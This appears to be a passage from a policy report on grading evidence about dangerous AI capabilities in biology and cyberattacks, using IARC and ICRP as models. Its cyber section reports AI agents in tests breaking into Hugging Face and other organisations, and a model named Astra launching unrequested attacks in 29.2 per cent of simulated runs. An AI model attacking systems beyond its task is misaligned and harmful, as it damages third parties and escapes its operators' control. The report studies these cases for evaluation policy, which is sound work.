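For biology, the question is whether an AI model substantially increases a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The best direct evidence is Hong and colleagues' trial with a harmless virus. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

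The table shows the main results.

| Result | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

AI gave no visible advantage in completing the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an advantage. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

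The researchers later combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows cell handling more clearly than text does.

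By IARC's standards, one study with such a wide margin of error is not evidence that AI gives no help. "Inadequate" seems the right rating for the evidence on completing the work. Someone who cared more about partial progress could defend "limited", because the advantage at most steps is credible but could be due to chance.

IARC's distinction between inadequate evidence and evidence of safety would have helped with another recent trial. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model with another developer's, Kimi K3, as an aid to novices planning how to reconstruct a virus. It concludes that neither model offers material help, although it mentions the small sample and a significant outlier. Such a sample can't support that conclusion, and comparing two models can't show how much either one adds to an ordinary internet search.

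The controlled tests gave conflicting results. Gupta and colleagues had people with a little scientific training write attack plans with or without a model, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used one. They counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. The uplift in biology did not meet these criteria. But nobody carried out the plans, and such a strict rule could miss a real effect that appeared in only one of the two situations.

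The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study with the opposite result. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Together, these results warrant a grade of "limited".

The evidence on component skills is strong. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, leading models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping with virology protocols. The biosecurity review reports that AI agents did better than the median expert on tasks such as designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work.

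Under IARC's table, inadequate evidence from people, limited evidence from tests and strong component skills would put biological uplift in Group 2B, "possible". If the panel graded the evidence from people as limited, biological uplift would move to Group 2A, "probable". IARC's working group on mobile phones had a similar disagreement over how to grade the evidence, and an AI panel should expect such disagreements often while it has so few trials.

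It isn't even obvious which stream each study belongs in. The study that found a 4.16-fold difference involved people, so a panel could count it in the first stream, but the participants worked only at computers. The streams also concern different models. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, while some of the evidence on component skills concerns later ones. AI models can become more capable between studies, a problem an IARC group does not face with a substance such as talc.

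#### Cyber capability

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. That same summer, the news agency Anadolu reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

Incidents like these can settle a question about capability much faster than cancer cases can settle a question about a chemical. A single well-documented break-in is sufficient evidence that AI agents can break into a real organisation, whereas one painter with lung cancer proves nothing about paint, because people who never paint also get lung cancer. Finding out how often agents would succeed, or how much they would help a human criminal, still requires comparisons.

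Controlled tests support the same conclusion. Anterola and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and models have been completing more of the steps. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In those tests, Astra completed an unrequested attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

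That result reflects both what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model that attacks unasked in 29 per cent of runs is clearly able to attack, but one that never does may be able to as well. Caputo and colleagues similarly describe capability tests as giving only a lower bound on what a model can do. A panel should therefore be slow to grade failed attacks as evidence that a model is safe.

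Whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of Critical is much less certain. The incidents do not show that AI agents can break into many hardened systems. "Limited" seems a fair rating for the evidence from the controlled tests, because OpenAI and Irregular reported different results against hardened targets.

| Question | People and incidents | Controlled tests | Component skills | Class on IARC's pattern |
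|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI models substantially help novices with weapons-related laboratory work? | Inadequate, or arguably limited | Limited | Strong | Possible (2B), or arguably probable (2A) |
| Can AI agents break into a real organisation? | Sufficient | Sufficient | Strong | Established (1) |
| Does Astra meet OpenAI's definition of Critical? | Inadequate, or arguably limited | Limited | Strong | Possible (2B), or arguably probable (2A) |

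The two questions about cyberattacks get different answers although much of the evidence is the same, so the wording of a threshold can matter as much as the test results. OpenAI may still have been right to rate Astra as Critical despite the bottom row, because a company can reasonably add safeguards when a dangerous capability is only probable, or even possible. IARC's pattern would have let OpenAI say how strong its evidence was and then explain separately why it chose to act.

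### What to adopt, adapt or leave

The table shows which features of IARC and ICRP an AI capability panel could use. "Adapt" means the purpose still applies but the procedure needs to change.

| Feature | Used by | Adopt, adapt or leave | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria before the verdict | IARC | Adopt | Experts should not have to argue about what "many" means after seeing the results. |
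| Separate grades for each kind of evidence | IARC | Adopt | Readers can see whether a verdict rests on real events or only on tests. |
| No policy advice from the panel that judges | IARC | Adopt | Members can assess a model without also deciding whether to delay it. |
| Published names and interests | IARC | Adopt | Developers now judge their own models, so independence is the main thing a panel would add. |
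| Public consultation on drafts | ICRP | Adopt for setting thresholds | People who would bear the risks and costs should have a say in the level, but not in what the tests show. |
| Invited Specialists | IARC | Adapt | Developers' engineers are needed to explain a model, but the panel also needs testers of its own. |
| Published evidence only | IARC | Adapt | Cleared members should see secret evidence, and the panel should publish its reasons and describe what it withheld. |
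| Consensus, with minority views in the published volume | IARC | Adapt | The evidence is often borderline, so the panel should also publish how many members disagreed. |
| Comparing the consequences of several possible limits | ICRP | Adapt | The method makes value judgments visible, but only cybercrime has nearly enough data for it. |
| Standing committees | ICRP | Adapt | They save months of preparation, but members need fixed terms and outside review. |
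| A new group of experts for each evaluation | IARC | Leave | Recruiting one takes longer than a new model is likely to stay in the lead. |
| Verdicts with no expiry date | IARC | Leave | Models, tools and safeguards change too quickly. |
| One numerical limit for everyone | ICRP | Leave for now | Neither compute, task length nor amount of use has a known relationship to harm. |
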